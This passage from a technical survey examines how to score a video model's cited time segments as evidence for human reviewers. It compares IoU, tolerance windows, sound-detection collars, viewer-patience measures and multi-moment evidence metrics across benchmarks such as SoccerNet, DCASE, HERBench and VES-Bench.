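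So using a single number about the dataset raised the score by 26 points, more than VideoChat-R1 had gained over its starting model from all its extra training. TimeLens-8B had already been selecting about the right part of the video for most of these questions. The 8-second clips would help some reviewers, in cases where the original clip ended too early, but there is no reason to think they made another quarter of all claims decidable.

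Xu and colleagues report a similar result for their own system, RELAY, which finds moments without training on annotated spans. On the 872 shared sentences, adding two seconds of padding at each end raised its R@0.5 from 26.4% to 74.5% under the original labels but left it almost unchanged under the TimeLens labels (41.7% to 41.6%). A reviewer would have received the same clips in both cases, each up to four seconds longer than without padding.

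Jin and colleagues tried a fixed ten-second rule that scores 31.7% on Charades-STA, about two thirds of the 48.0% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores when given the video. Many annotated spans start at the very beginning of the video, and the rule is counted as correct on any of those that last between 5 and 20 seconds.

However, a blind guesser needs to know how Charades-STA spans are laid out to reach 31.7%, which anyone can learn from the training data. Xu and colleagues gave a recent language model only the sentence and the length of the video. It almost always answered with nearly the whole video and scored 0.8%.

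An R@0.5 score on this benchmark is hard to interpret without such reference points. A rule that never sees the video scores about 32%, an independent person scores about 43% on Otani's sample of the test set, and the strongest models in Jin's comparison score close to 70%. Because these models match the benchmark more often than a person does, they have probably learned something the person wasn't told, most likely the usual length and position of the spans. They may also be better at finding events, but R@0.5 alone can't separate that skill from familiarity with the usual spans.

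A ten-point lead under one set of labels is therefore weak evidence for choosing a model to supply reviewers with clips. The evidence would be stronger if the lead held under a second set of labels and remained when every model's intervals had the same length.

### Whether people see what IoU measures

Another way to test the score is to show people localizations and ask how good they are. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) did this with boxes around objects in pictures, in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*. They surveyed more than 70 people and found that people sometimes preferred one localization error to another with exactly the same IoU.

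*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites an earlier finding that it is difficult to train people to distinguish IoU values between 0.3 and 0.7.

Strafforello's result should carry over to time, because IoU reduces different kinds of error to one number, whether the interval is too long, too short or displaced. In the label-switch example, shifting the 30-second clip by three seconds gave an IoU of 0.82 in either direction, but one of the two shifted clips missed the switch, and a reviewer would strongly prefer the other.

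It is less safe to assume that people's difficulty in judging IoU by eye carries over from boxes to clips. A person judging a box sees the whole picture, including any part of the object that the box cuts off, but a person watching a cited clip sees only the clip and can't tell that the label changed two seconds after it ended. The same IoU can also correspond to different errors in length. If a box has the right shape but covers half of an object's area, its sides are about 71% of the correct length, whereas a clip that covers half of a span is half as long as the span. People might therefore notice a difference between two clips even if they can't tell apart two boxes with the same IoUs.

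Ratings of boxes also don't measure how well the boxes help people do a task. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) is closer to the reviewer's situation because it measures how well people perform when they rely on detections of varying accuracy. People worked more efficiently when objects were marked with a dot at the centre instead of a box, and inaccurate positions affected their performance less. A dot doesn't show where the object ends, which is a large part of what IoU scores. It works in a picture because viewers see the surroundings at once. The video equivalent would be a single time at which the player opens, and the reviewer would then have to decide how far to watch in each direction.

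No participant in these studies judged a claim about a video from a cited clip, so the results don't show how often reviewers would judge correctly with the clip, or how much time it would save compared with the whole video. An experiment to measure both would have to vary overlap and sufficiency separately. In the label example, one group could watch from 100 to 126 seconds (IoU 0.87, no switch), another from 127 to 130 (IoU 0.10, with the switch), and a third the whole video. The experimenters would also have to measure how long reviewers search the video when a clip isn't enough.

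### Disagreeing about the boundary, disagreeing about the proof

Otani's and Hendricks's annotators were asked when something happens. Suppose the woman turns towards the door at 10 seconds, crosses the threshold at 13 and is out of sight at 14. One annotator marks 10 to 14 and another marks 13 to 14, so their IoU is 0.25, which is strong disagreement by the benchmark's standard. But if the claim is that the woman left the room, either clip is enough to confirm it, and two reviewers with different clips would reach the same verdict.

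People can also agree on the boundaries and disagree about what the clip shows. Two people might both mark the handling scene at the packing table as 100 to 130 seconds, but one sees the worker put on a new label and the other thinks the worker is smoothing down the old one. Their IoU is 1, and their disagreement is found only if someone asks them whether the clip proves the claim.

When several people have annotated the same query, the part that all their spans share is a reasonable first guess at the decisive moment. For the DiDeMo query "zoom in on man", three annotators marked the piece in which the camera zooms in, and the fourth marked that piece and the next one, in which the camera stays close. A clip that covers the shared part is more likely to include the decisive moment than one that only overlaps a single person's span. The guess fails when people have marked different occurrences,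 as with the gymnasts, because their spans may not overlap.

Xu and colleagues found both harmless and harmful disagreement in the same experiment on Charades-STA. For 105 sentences, the disagreement was about boundaries. RELAY's clip already had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the workers' median span and needed the two-second padding only to pass against the benchmark. For 12 other sentences, the padding also turned a miss into a hit, although the original clip didn't overlap with the workers' median span at all. In one of these cases, the sentence is about eating a sandwich, but the benchmark's span covers somebody drinking from a cup, and the workers placed the sandwich later in the video. Padding raised the clip's IoU with the benchmark from 0.07 to 0.54, so it counted as correct even though it still marked the drinking.

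## Tolerance windows in search, sport and sound detection

Careful people can disagree by a second or two about when an event starts, so a benchmark can reasonably accept any answer within that margin, called a tolerance window. Researchers have used such windows for years to score systems that search video or detect events in football videos and household sounds. Some allow a fixed error around an event's time, and some require a minimum share of overlap. Others model a viewer who starts watching at the cited time and gives up if nothing relevant appears. This last approach comes closest to the reviewer's situation.

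### An allowance around a single moment

Giancola, Amine and colleagues (2018), in *SoccerNet*, mark each event with a single time instead of a start and an end. Their dataset has 764 hours of broadcast football from 500 matches, and the task is to find the goals, cards and substitutions. They argue that the rules of football tie each event to an instant, even though nobody can say exactly when "scoring a goal" begins. A goal happens when the ball crosses the line, a card when the referee shows it, and a substitution when the new player enters the field.

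Each event then has a single time t, the model answers with a time t̂, and the answer counts if

|t̂ − t| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. A model submits many candidate times, each with a confidence, and the score for one class of event is its average precision (AP), which is high when the most confident candidates are right and few events are missing. The score for all classes, in the notation of *SoccerNet 2024 Challenges Results* (2024), is the mean

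mAP@δ = (1/|Γ|) Σ AP(γ, δ)

over the set Γ of event classes γ.

Giancola's group averaged this score over tolerances from 5 to 60 seconds. The SoccerNet challenges, yearly competitions that grew out of the dataset, later added a "tight" average over 1 to 5 seconds, which *SoccerNet 2023 Challenges Results* (2023) presents alongside the older "loose" one. *Deep learning for action spotting in association football videos* (2024) bases the choice between them on the application. The loose average is enough for counting goals, where the exact time doesn't matter, but analysing the action itself requires the tight one. A reviewer's task is closer to analysing the action.

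A loose tolerance window can hide imprecise timing. The first model that Giancola and colleagues tested was trained on one-minute pieces of video. Its mAP stayed at 62.3% for every tolerance above 60 seconds and fell as the tolerance shrank below that. The model could often identify which minute contained a goal but was much worse at locating the goal within that minute. A 60-second tolerance doesn't penalize this imprecision, but a reviewer might have to search two minutes of football around the cited time.

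Even the meaning of δ needs checking. *SoccerTrack v2* (2025), a dataset of panoramic football video, follows SoccerNet's evaluation code for ball actions and describes how that code differs from the obvious reading. A tolerance of 1 second is the full width of the window, so an answer must come within half a second of the event. This and two other differences, in how the code pairs answers with events and samples the precision curve, together change scores by a factor of two to four.

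The reasons for choosing a width are mostly practical. The 2024 challenge organisers chose 1 to 5 seconds for ball actions because those actions are fast. *SoccerTrack v2* uses 1 and 5 seconds to follow the SoccerNet protocol, which makes its results easier to compare but does not show how large an error a viewer can tolerate.

### Collars on sounds

In sound event detection, a program listens to a recording and reports, for example, that a dog barked from 3.2 to 4.0 seconds. Here researchers have traditionally put an allowance, called a collar, around both ends of the labelled sound. Bilen, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Robust Evaluation of Sound Event Detection*, write out the rule. If the labelled sound runs from s to e and the detection from ŝ to ê, the detection is correct when

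|ŝ − s| ≤ c and |ê − e| ≤ max(c, ρ(e − s))

With the common values of c = 200 milliseconds and ρ = 20%, the predicted start and end of a one-second sound must each be within 0.2 seconds of the true times. For a ten-second sound, the limit for the start is still 0.2 seconds, but the end may be off by 2 seconds. *Multi-encoder attention-based architectures for sound recognition with partial visual assistance* (2022) describes the 20% allowance as having a *maximum* of 200 milliseconds, which would reduce those 2 seconds to 0.2. This may only be a slip in the wording, but readers can't compare scores without knowing which rule the code applied, as with SoccerNet's δ.

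The collar is also much stricter on some sounds than on others, as Ferroni, Azcarreta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Sound Event Detection Metrics*. If a program reports a 30-second vacuum cleaner sound a quarter of a second late, the detection fails, although it covers more than 99% of the sound. But if a click lasts a tenth of a second, a detection of the same length placed 0.15 seconds too late passes, although a reviewer who played only that detection would hear none of the click.

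Bilen and colleagues object to collars mainly because people can reasonably divide the same sound in different ways. When a dog barks repeatedly, one listener labels a single event and another labels each bark. Suppose the label is one event from 300 to 306 seconds and the program reports two, from 300 to 302 and from 303 to 306. Neither has both the right start and the right end, so the collar rule counts one missed event and two false alarms, even though the program found almost all of the barking. The tutorial *Sound Event Detection* (2021) calls the use of collars "a significant weakness".

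### Required shares of overlap

The alternative from Bilen and colleagues has two conditions. First, a large enough share of each detection x must lie inside labelled sounds yᵢ of the right class:

Σᵢ |x ∩ yᵢ| / |x| ≥ ρ_DTC

Second, the detections xⱼ that pass this test must together cover a large enough share of a labelled sound y:

Σⱼ |xⱼ ∩ y| / |y| ≥ ρ_GTC

(The subscripts stand for "detection tolerance criterion" and "ground truth intersection criterion".) With one detection and one labelled sound, the two thresholds are minimum values for IoP and IoG. In the dog example, both detections lie inside the label and together cover five of its six seconds, so the barking counts as found even with both thresholds at 0.8. In the reverse case, where the labels mark two barks and the program reports one long event, the barks also count as found, because five sixths of the event lies inside the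 labels and it covers both of them.

Bilen's group rescored three systems from DCASE 2019, a competition in sound detection. The scores are F1-scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Rule | Baseline | Winner | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collars | 23.7% | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| Both shares at least 0.5 | 61.4% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Both shares at least 0.8 | 37.0% | 39.5% | 43.6% |

The baseline had looked far worse than the others, largely because it split sounds into pieces. With both thresholds set to 0.5, the baseline beat the winner, which came last of the three.

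The polyphonic sound detection score (PSDS), which the same paper introduces, adds another step. An F1-score depends on how confident the program must be before it reports a sound. PSDS therefore varies that setting and averages the share of events found over a range of false-alarm rates. If r(e) is the share found at a false-alarm rate e, adjusted if desired for uneven performance across classes, then

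PSDS = (1/e_max) ∫ r(e) de, for e from 0 to e_max

With both overlap thresholds at 0.5, the competition winner again came first at every false-alarm rate. The order of the three systems depended on what counted as a hit and how readily each system reported an event. Sound-detection researchers haven't settled on one rule either. *Sleep Sound Event Detection Powered by Learnable Multi-Resolution Adaptive Line Enhancer* (2026) uses an event-based F1-score alongside PSDS.

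*Tolerance to Irrelevance* (de Vries, Kazai and Lalmas, 2004) describes the rules of TRECVID 2001, a competition in searching video archives. A result counted only if it covered a minimum share of the relevant fragment and a minimum share of the result lay inside that fragment. The systems of the time had trouble meeting these conditions. The choice of thresholds also strongly affected the results, but nobody had a clear reason for any particular threshold. The next two competitions went back to scoring units of video that the organisers had fixed in advance.

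The DCASE scores show the same sensitivity, since raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers each system's score by about 20 points or more. One response is to choose a threshold that suits the intended use. *Multi-encoder attention-based architectures for sound recognition with partial visual assistance* reports two versions of PSDS for different uses, one that requires 70% of a detection to lie inside labelled sounds and one that requires 10%.

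Required shares solve the problem of the dog but not that of the label switch. The clip that stops two seconds too soon has an IoP of 1 and an IoG of 0.87, so it passes when the required share is 0.8.

### A viewer with limited patience

de Vries, Kazai and Lalmas started from the viewer. In their view, someone searching a video archive doesn't much care whether the system returns a fragment with accurate boundaries, and mainly needs a good place to start watching. Their imaginary viewer starts at the cited time ŝ and gives up after T seconds without relevant material. If the relevant material starts at t, the viewer finds it when

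0 ≤ t − ŝ ≤ T

They call T the viewer's *tolerance to irrelevance*. The end of the cited segment doesn't affect the score, because the viewer keeps watching for as long as the video is relevant. A system gets no additional credit for leading the viewer to a fragment that an earlier result already showed.

For T, de Vries and colleagues suggest 10 to 15 seconds, plus about 3 seconds for the viewer to get used to each new clip. These figures come from personal communication about a study of video browsing, and they say that T still needs to be calibrated by experiment. With T at 15 seconds, a viewer who tries 20 useless results wastes five minutes. One of their scores is the average of the precision measured each time the viewer has wasted another T seconds, up to a fixed limit. Time spent on relevant video doesn't count against the system.

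MediaEval, a series of competitions in multimedia search, put the idea into a working evaluation. *The search and hyperlinking task at MediaEval 2013* (Eskevich, Aly and colleagues, 2013) describes a task in which participants looked for known items in roughly 1,200 hours of broadcast television and linked moments in them to other parts of the collection. A system could return a segment with any start and length, so the organisers needed a rule for when it matched a segment that someone had judged relevant.

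*Adapting Binary Information Retrieval Evaluation Metrics for Segment-based Retrieval Tasks* (Aly, Eskevich and colleagues, 2013) offers three such rules. The most lenient accepts any overlap with relevant material. The second divides each video into bins of equal length and accepts a result if it starts in a bin that contains relevant material. The third assumes that the viewer watches for ℓ seconds from the start of the result, and accepts the result if those ℓ seconds include relevant material the viewer hasn't seen yet.

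Their sample output for 30 queries has a mean average precision of 0.30 under the any-overlap rule, 0.16 under the bin rule and 0.10 under the viewer rule. Of 2,984 returned segments, 789 count as relevant under the any-overlap rule and 348 under the viewer rule. Part of the drop comes from repetition, because the any-overlap rule counts every segment that overlaps the same relevant stretch. The rest comes from segments whose relevant part begins too late for the viewer, which can easily happen because the returned segments lasted two minutes on average.

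Liu and Oard (2006) made a similar proposal for searching recorded conversations in *One-Sided Measures for Evaluating Ranked Retrieval Effectiveness with Spontaneous Conversational Speech*. Annotators would mark only the points where a listener would want playback to begin, and an answer would earn partial credit that shrinks with its distance from such a point. They simulated 100 search systems and ranked them under 28 versions of the credit rule. In the version whose ranking agreed best with the others, credit falls steadily to zero at about 105 seconds. All 28 versions give an answer that comes too early the same credit as one that comes equally too late, which is a serious flaw for a viewer.

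### Starting early and starting late

Suppose a ten-minute video contains a single decisive event, from 300 to 301 seconds. The table shows what happens to viewers with a patience of 2, 5 and 15 seconds. The last column shows which fixed allowances would accept the cited start.

| Cited start | Wait before the event | Patience 2 s | Patience 5 s | Patience 15 s | Accepted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
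| 288 s | 12 s | misses it | misses it | sees it | ±15 s |
| 296 s | 4 s | misses it | sees it | sees it | ±5 s, ±15 s |
| 299 s | 1 s | sees it | sees it | sees it | ±2 s, ±5 s, ±15 s |
| 301 s | event is over | misses it | misses it | misses it | ±2 s, ±5 s, ±15 s |
| 304 s | event is over | misses it | misses it | misses it | ±5 s, ±15 s |
| 312 s | event is over | misses it | misses it | misses it | ±15 s |

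If an event starts at 300 seconds, a fixed tolerance treats segments starting at 299 and 301 seconds the same, because both are off by one second. But a reviewer who starts watching at 299 seconds only has to wait a second to see the event, while one who starts at 301 has already missed its beginning.

IoU has the same flaw, as the two shifted clips of the label switch showed. If the model cites 15-second segments, those that start at 288, 296 or 299 seconds contain the event and score 0.07, while those that start at 301 or later miss it and score 0. All of them fail at any usual threshold.

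A start in the middle of the event, say at 300.5 seconds, is harder to judge. Under de Vries's rule it is a miss because the event has already begun. Under Aly and colleagues' formula it is a hit because half a second of the event remains, although their description of the rule requires the viewer to encounter the *start* of the relevant content. The right rule depends on the claim. For example, the second half of a fall may show that a cup fell but not who pushed it.

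A late start can waste far more of a reviewer's time than an early one. De Vries and colleagues borrow a formula for searching the rest of a collection at random, in which finding one of r remaining items takes on average 1/(r + 1) of the remaining material. With a single event in the ten-minute video, that is half of what is left. If the event starts at 300 seconds, a viewer who starts at 299 loses one second, while one who starts at 301 wastes 15 seconds and then needs almost five minutes more, on average, to find it. The five-minute figure is pessimistic, because a sensible reviewer would rewind a little first and might find the event at once.

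A model that is uncertain about the time of an event should therefore cite a moment before its best guess. Suppose its guesses are equally likely to fall anywhere from 5 seconds too early to 5 seconds too late. If it cites the guess itself, half of its citations start after the event has begun. If it always starts 5 seconds earlier, a viewer willing to wait 15 seconds sees the event every time, after an average wait of 5 seconds. A fixed allowance of ±5 seconds would score the plain guesses higher, since it accepts all of them and only half of the earlier starts. Training a model on that allowance would therefore teach it to cite its best guess, and half of its citations would start too late.

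At least one evaluation took the direction of the error into account. Ward's *Guide to Interpreting the Metrics* (2013) describes a program that scores systems on the points they suggest for jumping into recorded conversations. The program simulates a listener and reports the average seconds early and the average seconds late separately, because it is better to arrive before the relevant stretch than after it has begun. In an earlier version, a simulated listener who landed in the middle would scan back to the beginning. Ward removed this because people who want something entertaining, for example, would probably keep listening from where they landed.

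A reviewer deciding a claim has more reason to go back in the video, provided something on the screen suggests it. An empty table might prompt the reviewer to look for the missing cup, but a package with an ordinary label gives no hint that a different one was there a second ago.

A viewer's patience also depends on what is on the screen. De Vries and colleagues let their viewer continue when relevance seems to be "starting to appear". A reviewer looking for a label switch would probably keep watching for more than 15 seconds if a worker were handling the package, and for less time if the table were empty. A single value of T can't capture this. Viewers differ as well, so De Vries and colleagues suggest using a range of values.

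### Random guesses and video length

The longer the window is compared with the video, the easier it is to hit by luck. For a single event at least T seconds into a video of length D, a random start falls within the viewer's window with probability T/D:

| Video length | 2 s window | 5 s window | 15 s window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6.7% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
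| 28 minutes (the CG-Bench average) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

A fixed allowance on both sides roughly doubles these rates. With 15 seconds of patience, a hit in the ten-minute video is good evidence that the model found something, but a hit in a 30-second clip is hardly any evidence. The personal videos in DiDeMo are at most 30 seconds long. If events are spread evenly over a 30-second clip, a model that always cites the first second also hits half of them.

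More events per video have the same effect. SoccerNet originally had one event every 6.9 minutes, or about one of each class every 21 minutes, so a random time had roughly a 10% chance of being within 60 seconds of an event of a given class. The 2023 challenge lists 110,458 actions in 17 classes, also across 500 games. If those games have the same total length, each class occurs about every seven minutes on average, and the chance rises to as much as 28%. With a tolerance of ±1 second, it is about 0.5%. Long events also make random guesses more likely to succeed. Ward found that an algorithm that picked points at random did surprisingly well on the training data, mostly because many of the relevant stretches were very long.

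Making the window a fixed share of the video would equalise these chances, but the window would no longer match a viewer's patience, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the video. The share that gives 15 seconds in a ten-minute video gives 0.75 seconds in a 30-second clip. It seems better to keep the window that suits the viewer and correct the score for chance. With a hit rate h and a chance rate q, a simple correction is (h − q)/(1 − q), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A hit rate of 60% with a 15-second window then becomes 0.59 in ten-minute videos and 0.20 in 30-second clips.

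### A hit without visible evidence

A model can correctly report an event and cite its annotated time to the second without giving the reviewer a view of it. This can happen in SoccerNet with substitutions made during the half-time break, which are an exception to the rules that nearly all of its annotated times follow for goals, cards and substitutions. Each match consists of two videos, one per half, so the moment when those players came on may not be in either video.

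The same can happen at the packing table if the worker's arm is in front of the label during the switch. A system log might record the new label at 128 seconds and the model might cite 127. That citation is a hit under a fixed allowance of ±2 seconds, and also for de Vries's viewer with 2 seconds of patience, but the reviewer would see the worker's sleeve instead of the label.

Tolerance windows are harder to apply to false claims. If the worker only smoothed down the old label, there was no switch, so there is no t from which to measure an error. An annotator could instead mark the smoothing, which lets the reviewer reject the claim, but would first have to work out which event the model mistook for a switch. SoccerNet counts a goal that never happened as a false alarm, wherever the model places it. That is a fair way to score a goal detector, but a citation that shows the ball hitting the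 post gets the same score as one that shows the crowd, and only the first lets a reviewer see that the claim is wrong.

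## Claims that depend on several moments

A tolerance window measures the distance between a cited time and one event, but many claims, such as those about order, change or number, depend on more than one. To check that a worker weighed a package before sealing it, a reviewer has to see both the weighing and the sealing. Recent benchmarks contain many questions of this kind. Of the 500 questions about 138 videos in *VideoZeroBench* (2026), 216 can be answered from a single frame, while 129 require either a long stretch of the video or evidence from distant parts of it. In *EG-VQA* (2026), questions have an average of 2.27 evidence segments. Benchmark designers choose their questions, so these figures don't show how often a model's own claims depend on several moments.

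### What each kind of claim needs

Claims differ in which moments a viewer must see. Many are also much easier to confirm than to refute, or the other way round.

| What the claim depends on | Example | What confirms it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of several moments | The worker weighed the package before sealing it | The weighing and the sealing | The same two events in the opposite order |
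| Any one of several moments | The worker wore gloves at some point | Any clear view of the gloves | Only the whole video |
| Every occurrence | The worker packed exactly three boxes | Only the whole video | Any four packings, or the whole video if there were fewer than three |
| The whole video | Nobody opened the back door | Only the whole video | One view of somebody opening it |

A sufficient citation for a claim about order includes a segment for each event. The reviewer also needs the times, because clips in a playlist don't show which event came first. Some claims about order require footage beyond the events they mention. For example, "The worker first touched the package after putting on gloves" implies that no touch came earlier, so the reviewer has to watch all the footage before the gloves go on.

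A claim that an object changed state requires footage of the object before and after the change. According to *Video-DCI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose questions need evidence from several videos, a single frame can show that an object is present, what it looks like or where it stands, but motion, order and change require footage that shows the relevant stages. A viewer may combine a "before" and an "after" only if they show the same object, and a cut between two plausible states doesn't prove continuity.

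In the kitchen video, the reviewer must recognize the same table in the shots at 5 and 40 seconds to conclude that the cup is gone. A continuous segment from 5 to 40 seconds also shows whether anybody took the cup.

When any one of several moments is enough to support a claim, the best citation is usually the clearest one. But no segment can refute such a claim. If the model claims that the worker wore gloves at some point and cites ten seconds of bare hands, the reviewer knows that the citation is bad but not that the claim is false. Claims about a particular scene are easier to reject, as with the smoothed-down label.

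Exact counts are hard to verify from clips. Clips of three packings show that the worker packed *at least* three boxes, but a fourth packing may have happened outside the clips. To confirm the exact count, the reviewer has to watch the rest of the video or trust that somebody else did.

A short segment usually can't confirm that something never happened either, unless the event would have left a visible trace. If a box has a seal that nobody can open and close again without damage, two seconds of the intact seal at the end of the video show that nobody opened the box through it. Without such a trace, the citation has to cover the whole period that the claim is about. The model can shorten that period by claiming less. For example, "Nobody opened the back door while the worker was away, from 200 to 260 seconds" takes a minute to check.

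### Overlap between two sets of segments

Benchmarks with several annotated spans per question still mostly score overlap. Chen, Di and Xie (2024), in *Grounded Multi-Hop VideoQA in Long-Form Egocentric Videos*, extended IoU to this case. Let P₁, …, Pₘ be the cited segments and G₁, …, Gₙ the annotated spans, with no overlap inside either group. Then

IoU = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Pᵢ ∩ Gⱼ| / |P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ ∪ G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ|

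When a claim depends on several moments, temporal IoU is still the time shared by the cited segments and the annotated spans, divided by the time that either group covers. IoP divides the shared time by the total length of the cited segments, and IoG divides it by the total length of the annotated spans.

The MultiHop-EgoQA benchmark has 1,080 questions about 360 first-person clips of three minutes each. A program searched written narrations of the videos for recurring actions, objects or places, and GPT-4o wrote questions about them. Graduate students then checked the questions and corrected the times. Questions have 2.1 annotated spans on average and six at most. Nearly 40% of the questions are about repeated activities, such as "How many times did I open the fridge?"

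People who tried a tenth of the questions had a mean IoU of 61.8%, compared with 16.7% for GeLM, a model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task, and 12.2% for GPT-4o. Of these two old models, GeLM was better grounded but gave worse answers, with an average score of 4.8 out of 10 against GPT-4o's 5.4.

The benchmark also reports the share of questions with an IoU above 0.3, which was 87.0% for people. That threshold is very lenient for counts. Suppose the fridge opens three times, for four seconds each. If a model correctly counts three openings but cites only one, its IoU is 4/12, or 0.33, and the citation passes even though it shows the reviewer only one opening.

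A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a question about the order of three scenes in a video. A frightened hunter appears from 70 to 76 seconds, a young woman opens an attic window from 118 to 125, and two frogs appear from 592 to 598. Together the scenes last 19 seconds. Here are four possible citations:

| Citation | Viewing time | IoU | IoG | Settles the order? |
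|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hunter and the woman only | 13 s | 0.68 | 0.68 | No |
| All three scenes, with 5 s of context on each side | 49 s | 0.39 | 1.00 | Yes |
| One second from each scene | 3 s | 0.16 | 0.16 | Yes, if a second is enough to recognise each scene |
| Everything from 70 to 598 s | 528 s | 0.04 | 1.00 | Yes |

The only citation that passes at 0.5 is also the only one that doesn't establish the order of the three events. It shows that the hunter comes before the woman, but the frogs could come before, between or after them, so three of the six possible orders remain. The last citation's low score is fair in one respect, because the reviewer would have to watch almost nine minutes of video. But the 49-second citation also fails, even though it is short and complete.

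The problem gets worse the more moments a claim depends on. If a claim needs n moments of equal length, a citation that leaves one out and is otherwise perfect has an IoU of (n − 1)/n. That is 0.50 for two moments, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. If the lengths differ, leaving out a moment lowers the IoU only by that moment's share of the total time. For example, if a claim depends on a 30-second handling scene and a one-second view of the address later on, a citation that leaves out only the address still has an IoU of 30/31, or 0.97.

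### Requiring every moment

Averaging over moments also hides incomplete citations. Suppose a model finds each required moment 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a claim needs three moments, the model finds all of them in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases. If a claim needs five, it finds all of them in 33% of cases. To find all three 80% of the time, it would have to find each one about 93% of the time.

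A model that finds one moment in a video is probably more likely to find the others, since clear footage makes every moment easier to find. Suppose each question depends on three moments and the model finds 80% of all moments. If it always finds either all three or none, it finds all three for 80% of questions. If it never misses more than one per question, it finds all three for only 40%. The per-moment average is the same in both cases, so a benchmark has to measure directly how often a model finds every moment.

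The direct way is to give credit only when a citation covers a whole evidence set. Yang and colleagues allow a question to have several acceptable evidence sets, S₁, …, S_L. They don't turn this into a score for citations, but one follows easily:

completeness = max over ℓ of ∏ c(I), for all moments I in S_ℓ

Here c(I) is 1 if the citation covers moment I well enough and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when the citation covers every moment in a set, and the maximum is 1 when at least one set is fully covered.

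With this score, the kinds of claim differ only in their evidence sets. A claim about the order of the three scenes has one set with three members. A claim that any one of ten moments can support has ten sets with one member each. If the worker packed five boxes, the claim "at least three" has ten sets, one for each way of choosing three packings. An exact count has one set, the whole video, and so does a claim that something never happens, unless a trace shows whether it happened.

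If the packing-table camera also caught the old and new addresses, the switch is one sufficient set of evidence and the two views of the address together are another. If an annotator puts all of these into a single list, a model that cites only the switch seems to have missed most of the evidence, although it cited everything the reviewer needs. The rule from Otani and colleagues accepts a match with any annotator's span, so it handles alternatives correctly only when each span is enough by itself.

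Finding alternative evidence takes work. In Video-DCI, a second annotator searched all of a question's videos for other evidence that would support the answer. If the annotator found any, the team rewrote or removed the question. This makes scoring simpler, but nobody can rewrite or remove claims for a reviewer, who has to check the ones the model actually made.

Video-DCI also gives partial credit. It matches each cited segment with at most one annotated span and averages the covered share over all the spans, which prevents one very long segment from getting full credit. In the three-scene example, the segment from 70 to 598 seconds would score 1/3 because it can match only one scene, while the citation without the frogs would score 2/3.

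On this measure, people covered 23.8% of the annotated evidence and the best model covered 10.6%. The people's citations weren't necessarily poor, because the annotated spans last 10 to 30 seconds and a person who cites three useful seconds scores low. The people also missed a lot, since only about half of the annotated spans ever appeared on their screens. Their answers averaged 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.61 for the best model, but the coverage score doesn't measure how many of their citations were complete.

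### How many frames a model needs

Another approach is to count the pieces of evidence a question requires. *HERBench* (Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues, 2025) contains 26,806 five-choice questions, each meant to require at least three separate pieces of visual evidence. They include questions about order, counts, and which of several actions never happens.

To compare their questions with those of other benchmarks, they define the *minimum required frame set*, or MRFS. A selection program ranks the frames of the video by how useful they seem for the question q. The model f then sees only the top k frames, Fₖ, and

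MRFS = min { k ≤ x : f(q, Fₖ) is the correct answer }

where x is the largest number of frames allowed, 16 in their comparison. The measure leaves out questions that the model answers correctly without any frames, and it is undefined for questions that the model still gets wrong with all 16. With Qwen2.5-VL as the model, the mean is 5.49 for HERBench and 2.61 for NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about everyday videos. Within HERBench, putting shots in order has the highest mean, 9.05.

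Despite its name, MRFS can be larger than the smallest set of frames that settles a question, because the model receives the frames in ranked order. If one frame settles the question but ranks tenth, the MRFS is 10. MRFS can also be too low, because the model has a one-in-five chance of guessing the answer. A lucky guess after two frames gives an MRFS of 2 even if the question needs six. Since the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL answers only 35.9% of HERBench correctly from 16 frames, the mean MRFS probably describes a minority of the questions.

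Ben-Ami and colleagues also tested people, which is more useful for judging what a reviewer needs. Six annotators who saw only the evidence frames, mixed with some irrelevant ones, answered 95.7% of 2,160 questions correctly. Six others who could search the whole video answered 88.8% of 240 questions correctly. The two groups answered different samples of questions, so the seven-point gap is only a rough guide. But people seem to answer questions at least as well from a small set of well-chosen frames as from several minutes of video.

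Evidence that is enough for a person may not be enough for a model. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the annotated spans to inspect, its average answer score rose only from 2.61 to 3.00. People in the study scored higher than 3.00 even though they had to find the evidence themselves, but they answered a different sample of questions.

No set of clips can confirm an exact count. People still got 97.7% of HERBench's action counts right from the evidence frames, compared with 84.2% from the whole video, but those frames already included every occurrence. The annotators only had to count what they saw, without checking that nothing was missing, which is the hard part for a reviewer.

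The multiple-choice format also makes it easier to identify an action that never happens. People answered 92.8% of these questions correctly from the evidence frames, but someone who sees four of the five listed actions can choose the fifth by elimination. A reviewer checking the claim "nobody opened the fridge" has no list of actions to eliminate.

### Whether the model saw all the evidence

Liu and colleagues built VES-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model has seen everything an answer depends on before it answers. It has 600 four-choice questions about 348 videos. Half the questions are about the order of events and half are about counts. The average video lasts 434 seconds, and the average question has 3.4 required intervals of 16.2 seconds each, or about 55 seconds of evidence.

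AI models drafted 1,024 candidate questions from video captions and proposed the intervals. Annotators then opened the video at each interval, corrected the boundaries and rejected the question if the video didn't show what it was supposed to. About 820 questions remained.

Liu and colleagues then ran a leave-one-out check. If a question had three intervals, a person and a separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each tried to answer it from every possible pair. The question stayed only if both judged that no pair was enough to answer it, which left about 700 questions. The team then removed questions that a language model could answer from the text alone or from a summary of the video, and a senior annotator resolved the remaining disagreements.

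The scores use the frames that a model decoded, meaning the frames it received as images before its final answer. For question i, let Fᵢ be the set of these frames, Gᵢ the set of required intervals, yᵢ the correct answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The symbol 1[…] is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Over N questions,

Cov@k = (1/N) Σᵢ ∏ 1[|Fᵢ ∩ I| ≥ k], for all I in Gᵢ

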